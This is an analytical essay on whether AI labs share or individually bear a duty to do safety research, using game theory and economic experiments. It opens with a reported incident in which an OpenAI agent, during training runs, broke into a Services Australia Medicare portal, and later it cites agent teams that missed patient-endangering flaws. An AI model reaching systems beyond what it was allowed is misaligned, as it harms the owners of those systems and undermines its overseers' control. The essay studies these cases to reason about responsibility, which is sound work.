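OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed a public address for reporting security problems. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness in its portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

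The harm seems to have been limited. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said much the same. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for what its models had done and how it had responded. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company later told a parliamentary inquiry it had taken steps to prevent a repeat.

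If Anthropic had published a perfect method in May 2026 for spotting agents that break into websites, it would have made no difference in June unless OpenAI had used it. OpenAI chose which safeguards the agent had and whether it could reach the internet, and it held the records of what the agent did. It was also the one able to warn Services Australia promptly. Rulli and Millum mention a similar duty in medicine, where a psychiatrist must warn people whom a dangerous patient threatens.

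Anthropic could check its own agents, and it told the same inquiry that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a blog report that draws on the Guardian. The review provided useful information about Claude, but it did nothing to fulfil OpenAI's duty to Australians.

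A competitor's research can increase what a lab must do. A lab may not be careless if it misses a kind of break-in that nobody knows how to detect, but it has a much weaker excuse if it doesn't use a good detection method that is already public.

The breach is weaker evidence that OpenAI had a duty to do general safety research, because limiting the agent's internet access and monitoring it more closely might have prevented the harm without any new discovery. The agent was running during internal training and evaluation, so the testing that each lab has a duty to do can also endanger outsiders.

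### What the objection does to the two theses

A defender of the collective duty can reply that general knowledge may come from anyone, but whoever runs a system must take care over it themselves. A restaurant, for example, relies on other people's science but does its own cooking. This answers the objection for general research, because a lab that uses a competitor's method well protects people as much as if it had invented the method.

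But the reply gives up the strong thesis. For a lab, care includes finding out what its own model does, and that is research. The lab may hire METR or another outsider to run the tests, but it must still give the tester access to the model, read the findings and act on them. If nobody tests the model, the lab can't excuse itself by saying that a capable outsider could have done so.

Under the weak thesis, each lab is already responsible for testing, safeguards and disclosure, so the objection does not refute it. The objection also explains why these tasks are the lab's responsibility even when someone else would do them better.

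A critic can add that taking care sometimes requires knowledge that nobody has. Suppose no known method stops a certain agent from breaking into websites. The lab that built it can look for a method, wait for someone else to find one, or keep the agent off the internet. It may wait only if it isn't exposing people to the danger while it waits. If it runs the agent online now, it cannot claim that a university was equally responsible for doing the missing research.

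This doesn't support the rival view, because if the university publishes a method that works, the lab can use it and stop looking for one. But it means that capable organisations are not equally at fault when too little research gets done, because the university failed to help with a danger that others created, while the lab went on creating it.

### Whether a careful lab must stay at the frontier

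Some people at AI companies argue that a careful lab has to build frontier models to be able to do safety research at all. In 2023, Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence, writing that "we believe it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". It argued that the most serious problems might arise only in systems with nearly human abilities, and that it could be "difficult or intractable to make progress on these problems without access". It also argued that some safety methods work only on large models, that researchers have to see how methods change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it.

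Anthropic acknowledged that, under this strategy, research meant to make AI safer might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. The company still relies on this argument for frontier research when it declines to promise a pause while others continue. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, yet "races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe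 AI company’* that the Center also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the Center's own newsletter, more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI faster. They are unlikely to share one view of how to do safety research. The statement criticizes what Anthropic does to get large models and does not dispute its reasons for wanting them.

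That complaint is serious even if Anthropic is right about the research. A laboratory that breeds a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine may do a great deal of good, but it still has to keep the virus from escaping, and the vaccine doesn't make up for a leak. Similarly, a lab that builds frontier AI to help everyone takes on a duty of care it would not otherwise have. Nate Soares, who signed the statement and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He is unsure whether a company can justify building a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that it would do so more safely than others. But he thinks a company that makes this choice must do everything it can to change the circumstances that seem to force that choice.

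Anthropic's reasons would also support doing less than racing. They show that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but a lab can give that access to outside researchers, as Anthropic does. A lab can also study a model without selling it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company could reply that a lab can easily withdraw outsiders' access, and that training new models takes money, which it earns by selling the current ones. Both points are fair, but those sales also give Anthropic a financial interest in believing the argument.

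The August study gives each side some support. Much of it used small open models, and the methods still worked on larger ones. But a model 4.7 times the size of a 2-billion-parameter model is still small, so this is weak evidence that the methods would work on frontier models. The experiment that came closest to the frontier needed a model that only Anthropic had.

A lead also helps safety only if the lab uses it for safety work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then pausing to work on alignment. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month by then, which would leave little time for research. The essay also lists points in Anthropic's favour, including that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

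The argument for staying at the frontier is harder to make if safety research is a collective duty. OpenAI and Google are at the frontier too, and if either would do the necessary research and publish it, Anthropic would not have to be there for it to get done. Anthropic must therefore also argue that its competitors would do too little research or do it badly. That may be true, but OpenAI or Google could say the same about Anthropic, and each lab could then cite the others' carelessness as its reason to keep building.

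## The volunteer's dilemma and diffusion of responsibility

On the street where the power has failed, one phone call is enough, but the caller may spend half an hour on hold. Each household would rather a neighbour called, but would rather call than spend the night in the dark. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled situations like this as a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Labs play a similar game if one lab's research would be enough for all of them and each would prefer a competitor to pay for it.

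The volunteer's dilemma models players who have no duties and care only about their own gains. Experiments show how real people differ from these players. The game is relevant to the strong and weak theses because a duty that ends once somebody has acted gives every lab a reason to wait for another to act first.

### How the game works

In the volunteer's dilemma, N players decide at the same time, without talking, whether to volunteer. If at least one does, everybody gets a benefit b; if nobody does, everybody gets nothing. Each volunteer loses c, which is smaller than b. So a volunteer always ends up with b − c, while a player who holds back gets b if someone else volunteers and nothing otherwise.

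In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own choice. One kind of equilibrium has a single volunteer whom everyone can identify in advance. If the household at number 12 always phones, the others have no reason to, and number 12 has no reason to stop, because the street would then stay dark. There are N such equilibria, one for each player. They are efficient because the job always gets done and only one player has to do it. But the volunteer ends up worse off than everyone else, and players who cannot talk have no way to agree on who it should be.

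Identical players in that position might each volunteer with the same probability p. They will leave the choice to chance only if volunteering and holding back are equally good on average. The other N − 1 players all hold back with probability (1 − p)^(N−1), so this requires:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

Rearranging gives (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b, and therefore:

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody volunteers if all N players hold back. The probability of that is (1 − p)^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

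Suppose restoring the power is worth €10 to each household and phoning costs €2 worth of time, so c/b is 0.2. The table shows the results, rounded to whole percentages.

| Players | Each volunteers | Nobody volunteers | Exactly one does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 4 | 42% | 12% | 33% | 55% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 33% | 51% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% | 32% | 48% |

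Larger groups fail more often, although they contain more people who could help. A household is undecided about phoning only if the chance that all its neighbours hold back is exactly 20%. If the chance were higher, it would certainly phone, and if it were lower, it would certainly not. In a longer street, each neighbour must therefore be less likely to phone for that chance to stay at 20%. The street stays dark if the neighbours all hold back and this household does too. As the street grows, this household almost always holds back, so the chance of failure rises towards 20%.

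Each household gains €8 on average, however many neighbours it has. It would gain the same if it lived alone and made the call itself, because the losses from nobody calling and from unnecessary calls cancel out the advantage of having neighbours.

The game therefore produces both neglect and duplication. With five players, nobody acts 13% of the time, and at least two act 53% of the time. This is evidence for the collective-duty model as an account of what labs do, because under that model, both problems result from the same uncertainty about who will act. If every lab did its own share regardless of the others, duplication would be normal, but a lab would have no reason to do less as more competitors became capable of the work.

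### How sure a player should be before holding back

A household that cares only about itself won't phone if it is more than 80% sure that a neighbour will. A household that cares equally about all five on the street would need to be at least 96% sure, because a night without power costs the street €50 in total and a call costs €2. In general, the threshold is 1 − c/b for a selfish player and 1 − c/(Nb) for one who counts everybody's benefit equally.

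If every household reasoned in the second way, the chance that nobody phoned would fall from 13% to about 2% with five households, and from 17% to about 1% with ten. Larger groups do worse in Diekmann's game only because each player ignores what the others lose.

The Islamic jurists allowed people to stand aside if they had good grounds for assuming that others had acted. The calculation suggests that those grounds must be stronger when acting is easier and when more people would suffer if nobody acted. Since an AI accident could harm many people outside the labs, a lab would need to be much surer that a competitor was doing the necessary research than if it considered only its own losses.

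### Experiments on group size

*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested the theory with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Players earned $1.00 if somebody volunteered and $0.20 if nobody did, and volunteering cost $0.20. They played 20 rounds, so they had time to learn. As the theory predicts, individuals volunteered less in larger groups. But groups without a volunteer became rarer as group size increased, which is the opposite of the prediction.

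*Application*, an online chapter that reanalyses the data, gives volunteering rates from a statistical model fitted to the players' choices. The table compares these rates with the equilibrium rates, and the chances of failure are calculated from the volunteering rates.

| Group size | Each volunteers: equilibrium | Each volunteers: fitted | Nobody does: equilibrium | Nobody does: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
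| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

The fitted model assumes that people usually choose whichever option pays better but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the two options pay about the same. Mistakes move everyone's chance of volunteering towards 50%. In a group of twelve, where each player should volunteer only 12% of the time, mistakes make people volunteer more, and a small increase from each player makes it much less likely that nobody volunteers. Players also differed more than mistakes alone would explain, so Goeree and colleagues tried versions of the model in which some people enjoy volunteering or dislike doing a job that someone else has also done.

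*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested whether this still holds in much larger groups. In Amsterdam and Valencia, 648 people in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100 each decided once whether to volunteer. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others.

At the lower price, 31% volunteered in groups of 3, and 20% to 23% in the larger groups. At the higher price, the rates were 20% in groups of 3, 11% in groups of 15, 23% in the group of 39 and 18% in the group of 92. The theory predicts less than 1% in the largest groups. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but only 67% of the groups of 3 had one at the lower price and 41% at the higher price.

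Kopányi-Peuker had only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each price. But when a fifth of the members volunteer, a group that large will hardly ever fail, though it will waste a lot of effort. In the group of 103, about 22 people each gave up €5 for something that one of them could have provided. Small groups were much more likely to get nothing, and frontier labs are a small group.

### Volunteering at work

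In a laboratory game, volunteering usually has no effect beyond the payment. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, studied people doing a real job. They hired more than 2,000 people through a German website for short online tasks and paid them €0.90 each to check 30 user comments for hate speech. They then offered most of them a second batch as a team task. If at least one member did it, every member would get another €0.90. The workers did not know whether anyone else had already volunteered.

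Between 51% and 55% volunteered, and the rate did not differ significantly between teams of 3, 30 and 300. Workers knew how big their teams were, since 93% remembered the size correctly. Pay also affected whether people did the work. When there was no team bonus and each person's pay depended only on their own choice, 68% did the second batch for €0.90 and 27% did it for nothing. Team size again made no difference in a second experiment with 2,733 participants.

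Workers who thought a teammate was likely to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, by about half a percentage point for each additional point of confidence. Someone who wants only the money should do the opposite, because their own effort is less useful when a teammate is likely to volunteer. On average, workers in the larger teams put the chance of another volunteer at about 70%, when it was practically 100%. Even by their own estimate, volunteering raised their expected pay by only about €0.27.

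Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people who thought most of their colleagues were helping did not want to seem lazy, to themselves or to the employer. But the researchers did not manipulate these beliefs, so people who had already decided to volunteer may have assumed that others were like them. If the first explanation is right and also holds for labs, a competitor's visible safety work could encourage a lab to do more instead of giving it an excuse to stop.

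A further experiment with 338 people varied the purpose of the second batch. When the instructions stressed that researchers would use the ratings, 73% volunteered in teams of 3 and 64% in teams of 30, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the instructions said that nobody would use the ratings, the figures were 72% and 55%, a significant difference. So people may pay less attention to team size when the work is useful. The evidence is modest, though, because volunteering fell in the larger teams under both sets of instructions and each condition had few participants.

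Safety research has an obvious purpose, and many safety researchers care about that purpose. This is a reason to expect them to volunteer more than Diekmann's selfish players, but a weaker reason to expect the same of the executives who decide how many researchers to employ.

### Unequal costs

Some labs can do a given piece of research more easily than others, for instance because they already have the right tools and staff. Similarly, suppose two people see someone drowning, and only one of them swims well. Diekmann's theory makes the strange prediction that, in an equilibrium where both choose at random whether to help, the poor swimmer is more likely to attempt the rescue. The good swimmer is so willing to help that they would be tempted to hold back only if they strongly expected the other person to help.

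Healy and Pate (2009), in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested the dilemma with 144 students in groups of two and six, randomly regrouped in each of 24 rounds. If anyone volunteered, everyone in the group was paid $1.00 instead of $0.20. Volunteering cost some players $0.20 and others $0.60. For a pair with different costs, the theory implies that the low-cost player volunteers 25% of the time and the high-cost player 75%.

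The students did nearly the opposite. When both players knew the costs, the low-cost player volunteered 92% of the time and the high-cost player 16%. If they chose independently, neither would have volunteered in about 7% of these pairs. When both players had low costs, each volunteered only 51% of the time, so on the same assumption about 24% of pairs would have had no volunteer. A clear difference in cost evidently helped people see who should volunteer. In groups of six with mixed costs, 53% of low-cost players and 7% of high-cost players volunteered.

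Players coordinated less well in sessions where Healy and Pate let them know only the possible costs, not each other's actual costs. When those sessions are included, the rates for pairs with different costs are 84% and 27%. Labs are probably closer to this case, since a company can see its competitors' publications but not what the work cost them.

### Tasks that need several volunteers

One volunteer may not be enough for a safety problem that requires several labs' models or data. In *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, Bolle and Spiller (2016) put people in groups of four and varied how many had to contribute for the group to succeed. Contributing always cost 40% of what success was worth to the player. Participants played eight rounds with each requirement, and the groups changed after every round.

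| Contributors needed (of four) | Players who contributed | Chance of success if choices are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 83% |
| 2 | 53% | 72% |
| 3 | 62% | 51% |
| 4 | 78% | 36% |

People contributed more when the group needed more contributors, but the chance of success still fell. When all four players had to contribute, none could leave the task to the others, but three could still lose what they had paid because the fourth held back. The players improved with practice, and in the second half of the experiment 90% contributed when all four had to, which would raise the chance of success to about 66%.

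Players were also more likely to contribute if their choice had decided the outcome of the previous round, even though they were now in a different group. People seem more willing to contribute when they have recently learned that success can depend on them. A lab that sees a joint safety project fail for lack of one participant might take the next invitation more seriously.

### Waiting is not the same as feeling less responsible

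Economists often call it diffusion of responsibility when people volunteer less in larger groups, but this could have two different causes. One is strategic waiting, where a household would phone if it knew nobody else would, but delays because a neighbour may phone instead. The other is a weakened sense of responsibility, in which case the household may not have thought about its neighbours' plans at all.

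A weak sense of responsibility can keep people from phoning even when they have no strategic reason to wait. If the household learns that nobody has phoned and nobody else will, it has no strategic reason to keep waiting, but it may still feel that the call was somebody else's business. Likewise, if phoning had no downside, there would be nothing to gain by waiting, but people might still not feel responsible enough to call.

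In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) studied who waits for someone else to volunteer. Everyone in a group of two to eight received $10 except one member. Any of the others could give up $1 or $4 so that this member got the rest of $10. They had 30 seconds to volunteer and could choose in advance to do so at the first or last moment. Only the first volunteer paid, and the players did not learn whether anyone had volunteered.

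When helping cost $1 and was anonymous, an estimated 22% of people wanted to be the one who helped and volunteered at once, 38% were willing to help only as a last resort, and 21% would not have helped even if nobody else could. The rest volunteered later than the first group but sooner than the second. When helping cost $4, only 15% wanted to be the one who helped, 15% were willing as a last resort, and 40% would not have helped at all. Unlike in Diekmann's game, the helper gained no money in any of these cases.

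The estimate for the last-resort category includes anyone who would have helped when alone but did not volunteer in a group, so it may count people who felt less responsible as well as people who were strategically waiting for someone else to volunteer. The experiment provides stronger evidence that a sizeable minority will act without waiting for anyone. These people could keep a collective duty from failing, although they might end up doing most of the work.

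Strategic waiting is clearest when players can see how much time is left. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited them all. The round ended as soon as someone invested. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those, the volunteer invested only in the last moments. These volunteers evidently knew that someone had to act and hoped until the end that someone else would.

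### Bystanders

The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on emergencies. After the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, newspapers claimed that almost 40 neighbours had watched and none had reported it. Researchers later found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but by then the story had prompted many experiments.

In the best known of these, from 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané staged a seizure and recorded whether a participant reported it. In Kopányi-Peuker's summary, the groups had two, three or six members, including the participant and the supposed victim. The more bystanders there appeared to be, the less likely the participant was to report the seizure. No money depended on the decision, so strategic waiting is a less natural explanation of the result, but still a possible one, because a participant could have thought that somebody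 else was already getting help.

The experiment also could not show whether victims are worse off in a crowd, because each group had only one real participant and the others were staged. If a lone bystander helps 80% of the time and each of five bystanders independently helps 40% of the time, at least one of the five will help 92% of the time, so the victim is safer even though each person is half as likely to help. Goeree and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger groups. So even if every lab felt less responsible because other labs existed, it would not follow that less of the necessary research got done.

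Recent evidence shows something similar in AI systems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one Claude agent or a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it endangered patients and to try to repair it. Across five models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained much less on a second task, recommending news articles.

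Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety often helped, most reliably when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements. This evidence comes from AI agents that worked for a manager and tended to stay within their assigned tasks, whereas labs have no manager and choose their own tasks. The agents are more like the staff inside one lab, where each team might assume that another is checking the finished model.

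### Labs that act repeatedly

Players in most of these experiments met once or changed groups after every round. Labs deal with the same few competitors for years, so they could settle into one of the efficient equilibria in which everybody knows who will act.

*The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma* (Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet, 2021) studied how this happens without discussion. Its 192 participants played in groups of three that stayed together for 48 rounds, and they saw one another's choices. Each member earned €0.80 if someone volunteered. Volunteering cost the volunteer €0.50, except that in half of the groups one member could do it for €0.30.

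Groups with equal costs took turns, with all three members volunteering in sequence, in 34% of rounds. Groups with unequal costs took turns in only 7% of rounds, but the low-cost member volunteered alone in 30%, ending each of those rounds with €0.50 while the other two had €0.80 each. Stable arrangements were far from universal, even though the groups had only three members and the players had perfect information.

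In a separate task at the start, the participants divided money between themselves and a stranger. Groups whose members had been more generous in that task took turns volunteering less often. A later analysis suggests that generous people were keener to volunteer, so more than one of them often did, while selfish people learned sooner that taking turns would earn them the most. Labs full of conscientious researchers might likewise all take on the same problem. In a second experiment, a player who stood out in some way became the regular volunteer only if volunteering also cost that player less. Being able to do safety research cheaply may therefore do more to make a lab the regular volunteer than a reputation for caring about safety.

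Pairs behave similarly. In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, Kloosterman and Mago (2023) found that two players with equal costs mostly took turns. When one player always had a higher cost, the low-cost player was more likely to volunteer, but behavior varied widely between pairs. When the difference in cost is permanent, the efficient arrangement is that the same player bears the cost every time, and people disagree about whether that is fair.

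The same problem arises when someone has to hold others to their duties. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) examines groups in which any one member could punish a rule-breaker, but at a cost. When the cost was the same for everyone, people were less willing to punish in larger groups. When one member could punish at a lower cost, groups tended to leave it to that person. A lab that publicly criticises a competitor for skipping safety tests does a similar job for everyone, and may prefer that another lab do it.

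### Labs that watch one another and compete

Unlike players in Diekmann's game, who must decide at the same moment, labs can read what others publish and step in if a problem remains unsolved. This should make complete failure less likely. But labs publish only at the end of a project, so a silent competitor may be close to a solution or may have done nothing. Babcock's players could also wait until the last seconds because they saw the clock, whereas nobody knows when a safety problem must be solved. A lab willing to act as a last resort may therefore start too late.

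Competition increases what a lab loses by volunteering. Players in Diekmann's game care only about what they receive themselves, but a lab also cares about its lead. Suppose a piece of research is worth 10 to each of four labs, and a lab gives up 2 to do it. If the labs behave like Diekmann's players, there is a 12% chance that nobody does the research. If the lab that does it also loses 5 because its competitors put their staff and computers to work on products instead, its total loss is 7, and the chance that nobody does the research rises to 62%. If it would lose 9 rather than 5 to competition, the total loss of 11 would exceed the benefit, and a purely self-interested lab would not do the research even if it were certain that no other lab would.

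Public credit can offset some of this. In one version of their experiment, Bergstrom and colleagues announced to the room who had paid to help. The share of people eager to be the one who helped rose from 22% to 36% when helping cost $1, but only from 15% to 19% when it cost $4. If labs respond similarly, the prestige of publishing will attract them mainly to safety research that takes few resources, and less to projects that take their best researchers away from products.

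These experiments also studied individuals, who can feel responsible in a way that a company can't. None of them shows how executives decide what their company owes when a competitor could act instead. Strategic waiting, diffusion of responsibility, and a sincere belief in the strong thesis would all lead a lab to cut its safety research when a rival is doing plenty, so we can't tell from the cut alone which one caused it.

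The two motives lead to different behavior when a competitor abandons necessary research. Suppose continuing that research would burden a lab more than it would benefit the lab. A lab that had been waiting only for its own benefit would leave the work undone, while one that believed in a sufficiency duty would take it up if the burden was reasonable. On the rival view, the competitor's withdrawal would not by itself increase what the lab owed.

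## Free-riding on other labs' safety research

Much safety research differs from the volunteer's dilemma because findings often add up, and each may cost a lab more to produce than the lab gains from it. Economists model this situation with the linear public-goods game, in which a selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

### One round of the game

Four players each have 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including players who contributed nothing. If gᵢ is player i's contribution, that player ends the round with:

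20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

Suppose the players are labs. Lab A contributes all its tokens, B and C contribute half of theirs, and D contributes none. The project then holds 40 tokens and pays 16 to each lab.

| Lab | Contributes | Keeps | Receives from the project | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 16 | 36 |

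If all four had contributed everything, each would have ended with 32 tokens. If nobody had contributed, each would have kept 20, so A is worse off than if the project had never existed. For each token contributed, the contributor loses 0.6 tokens after counting their own return, and the other three gain 1.2 between them.

During a power cut, a household will phone the electricity company if it expects that none of its neighbours will. D has no such reason to contribute to the common project, because it loses 0.6 on each token it contributes, whatever the others do. But the fortieth token is worth as much to the group as the first. If a lab stops doing safety research after a rival's success, the group therefore loses very little if the research is like the phone call, but if it is like the common project, the lab's next contribution would have been as valuable as before.

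### Do larger groups do worse?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that larger groups fall further short of providing the best amount of a public good, because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit and social pressure is less effective. If Olson was right, free-riding on safety research should get worse as more companies reach the frontier.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested this idea in 87 experiments with 1,908 students. Each student had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. Most played for extra credit on a university course, with several days between rounds, which made groups of 100 affordable. The researchers varied both the size of the group and the return, meaning what each member received from one token in the project. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation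 in Small Groups*, calculated the average share of tokens that each size of group contributed:

| Return per token | Groups of 4 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 40 | Groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 18% | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 43% | 44% | 39% | 38% |

At the lower return, the large groups provided the good more efficiently, contrary to Olson's prediction. At the higher return, size made no significant difference. Extra credit doesn't explain the result, because three groups of 40 that played for cash contributed even more.

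Isaac and colleagues suggested that people contribute partly to encourage others. With a return of r, a player who puts in one token loses 1 − r, and recovers the loss if the others put in a total of (1 − r)/r tokens. At a return of 0.30, that is about 2.3 tokens. The other three members of a group of four must contribute an average of 0.78 each, but in a group of 100, 0.02 each is enough. This reasoning implies that even large groups should contribute little if the return is very small. To test this, the researchers ran groups of 40 with a return of 0.03, where the others would have to contribute an average of 0.83 each. Contributions fell steeply over the ten rounds.

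These experiments kept the return per member the same as the group grew, so each contributed token returned a total of 1.2 tokens to a group of four and 30 to a group of 100. Published knowledge can work this way, because a fifth lab can use a method without making it less useful to the other four. But part of Olson's argument was that each member's return shrinks as the group grows, and earlier experiments by Isaac and Walker found more free-riding when it did. Labs' returns could shrink too, because a safer product may attract customers when one company has it, but much less when five do.

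Nosenzo and colleagues studied groups of two to eight, which are closer in size to the set of frontier labs. At a return of 0.30, groups of eight contributed 23% of their tokens and groups of four only 11%. At 0.75, groups of every size began by contributing about three-quarters of their tokens, but contributions fell faster in the larger groups, and over all ten rounds pairs contributed the most and groups of eight the least. So Olson's claim held only where cooperation began well. A new competitor may therefore do the most harm when the existing labs are already sharing generously.

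Contributions also fell more slowly when players expected more rounds. In a 60-round game that Isaac and colleagues ran with experienced players, contributions started at 51% and were still 19% in the last round. Labs have no known last round, so the steep declines in ten-round games probably exaggerate how quickly cooperation between them would fail.

### People who give if others give

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students in Zurich to play the game with the same payoffs as in the worked round. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. The tables could determine real payments, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. They played only once, so nobody could contribute to influence later rounds.

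Half of the students contributed more when others did. Thirteen, or about 30%, contributed nothing whatever the others gave. Another six contributed more as the others' contributions rose to about half their tokens, and less after that. Even the conditional givers mostly favoured themselves a little. Only four always matched the others exactly, and 12% of the conditional givers' answers were higher than the others' average.

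One free-rider can ruin cooperation among such people, even if none of the others means to let the project fail. Suppose three players start by contributing 10 tokens each and then always match the other players' average from the previous round, while a fourth contributes nothing. The three each contribute 6.7 tokens in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth.

This gives Olson some support. If 30% of people are free-riders, a random group of four has a 76% chance of including at least one, and a group of eight has a 94% chance. Nosenzo and colleagues mention this "bad apple" explanation for why cooperation fails more often in larger groups. But a single free-rider also lowers the average contribution less in a larger group, and Fischbacher and colleagues did not vary group size, so their experiment does not test Olson's claim directly. It does suggest that a group's success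 depends on its members as well as its size.

### Chip makers that pooled their research

Companies, unlike the students, can sign contracts to pay for research together. In 1987 fourteen American chip makers formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve semiconductor manufacturing. It spent roughly $200 million a year, and the US government paid about half. Each member had to contribute 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

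Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, examined how SEMATECH membership affected companies' total research spending, including what they paid to SEMATECH. Spending should have risen if companies joined to commit themselves to research that also helps competitors, and fallen if they joined to avoid duplicating work. For example, if all fourteen companies would each have spent $10 million testing the same machine, one shared $10 million test would save $130 million without any loss of knowledge.

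Irwin and Klenow compared six members with other American firms in the industry between 1970 and 1993, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all of them. Membership seemed to lower research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. They estimated the saving at about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending, and concluded that members were mainly cutting duplicated work.

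That figure is less reliable than it looks. Flamm and Wang repeated the analysis in *SEMATECH Revisited* and found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results. One effect they had reported as −1.04 percentage points came out as −0.01. Some firms in the sample did not make chips. Some of Flamm and Wang's tests still showed lower spending among members, but other methods and later data gave estimates too imprecise to settle the question.

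They also objected that sharing can increase research. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of preliminary work before they can start a $50 million project that will earn $100 million. Alone, each would spend $110 million to earn $100 million, so neither begins. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million and both go ahead. Access to other companies' results can therefore raise or lower a company's research budget, depending on whether those results replace its own work or make more of it worthwhile.

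For the same reason, a lab that cuts its safety budget after a rival publishes a method is not necessarily free-riding. It may know just as much as before for less money. But SEMATECH's members had paid for the work they shared, and the consortium's rules protected them. At first, equipment makers that developed a product with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. A lab that downloads a competitor's tool pays nothing, so the saving may be efficient but still unfair to the competitor.

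### Why labs may do too little, and what they gain anyway

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives two reasons why AI companies may do too little safety research: other companies benefit from it, and much of its cost is fixed and upfront. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, so he has a professional interest in his argument that insurers could help correct the problem, but both reasons are standard economics.

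Suppose a way to detect deception costs $50 million to develop and would be worth $30 million to each of four labs. It would be worth $120 million to them together, but no lab would pay for it alone. A lab also can't fund part of the work and count on part of the benefit, because half a method may detect nothing. If the method were worth $60 million to each lab, any of them would be willing to pay for it alone, but each would prefer that another lab did, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

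A lab also gains privately from some safety research. Customers will leave a company whose agents delete their files or ignore their instructions. A good reputation attracts staff, and courts may make a careless company pay for the harm it causes. In the linear game, such benefits raise the contributor's return. Even a selfish lab would contribute everything it had if it got back more than one token for each token it put in.

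These benefits are greatest for failures that customers notice. Trout argues that market pressure does much less to prevent catastrophes that harm people outside the company's business. Liability also has a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on research that removed the danger, although the public would gain five times what the research cost.

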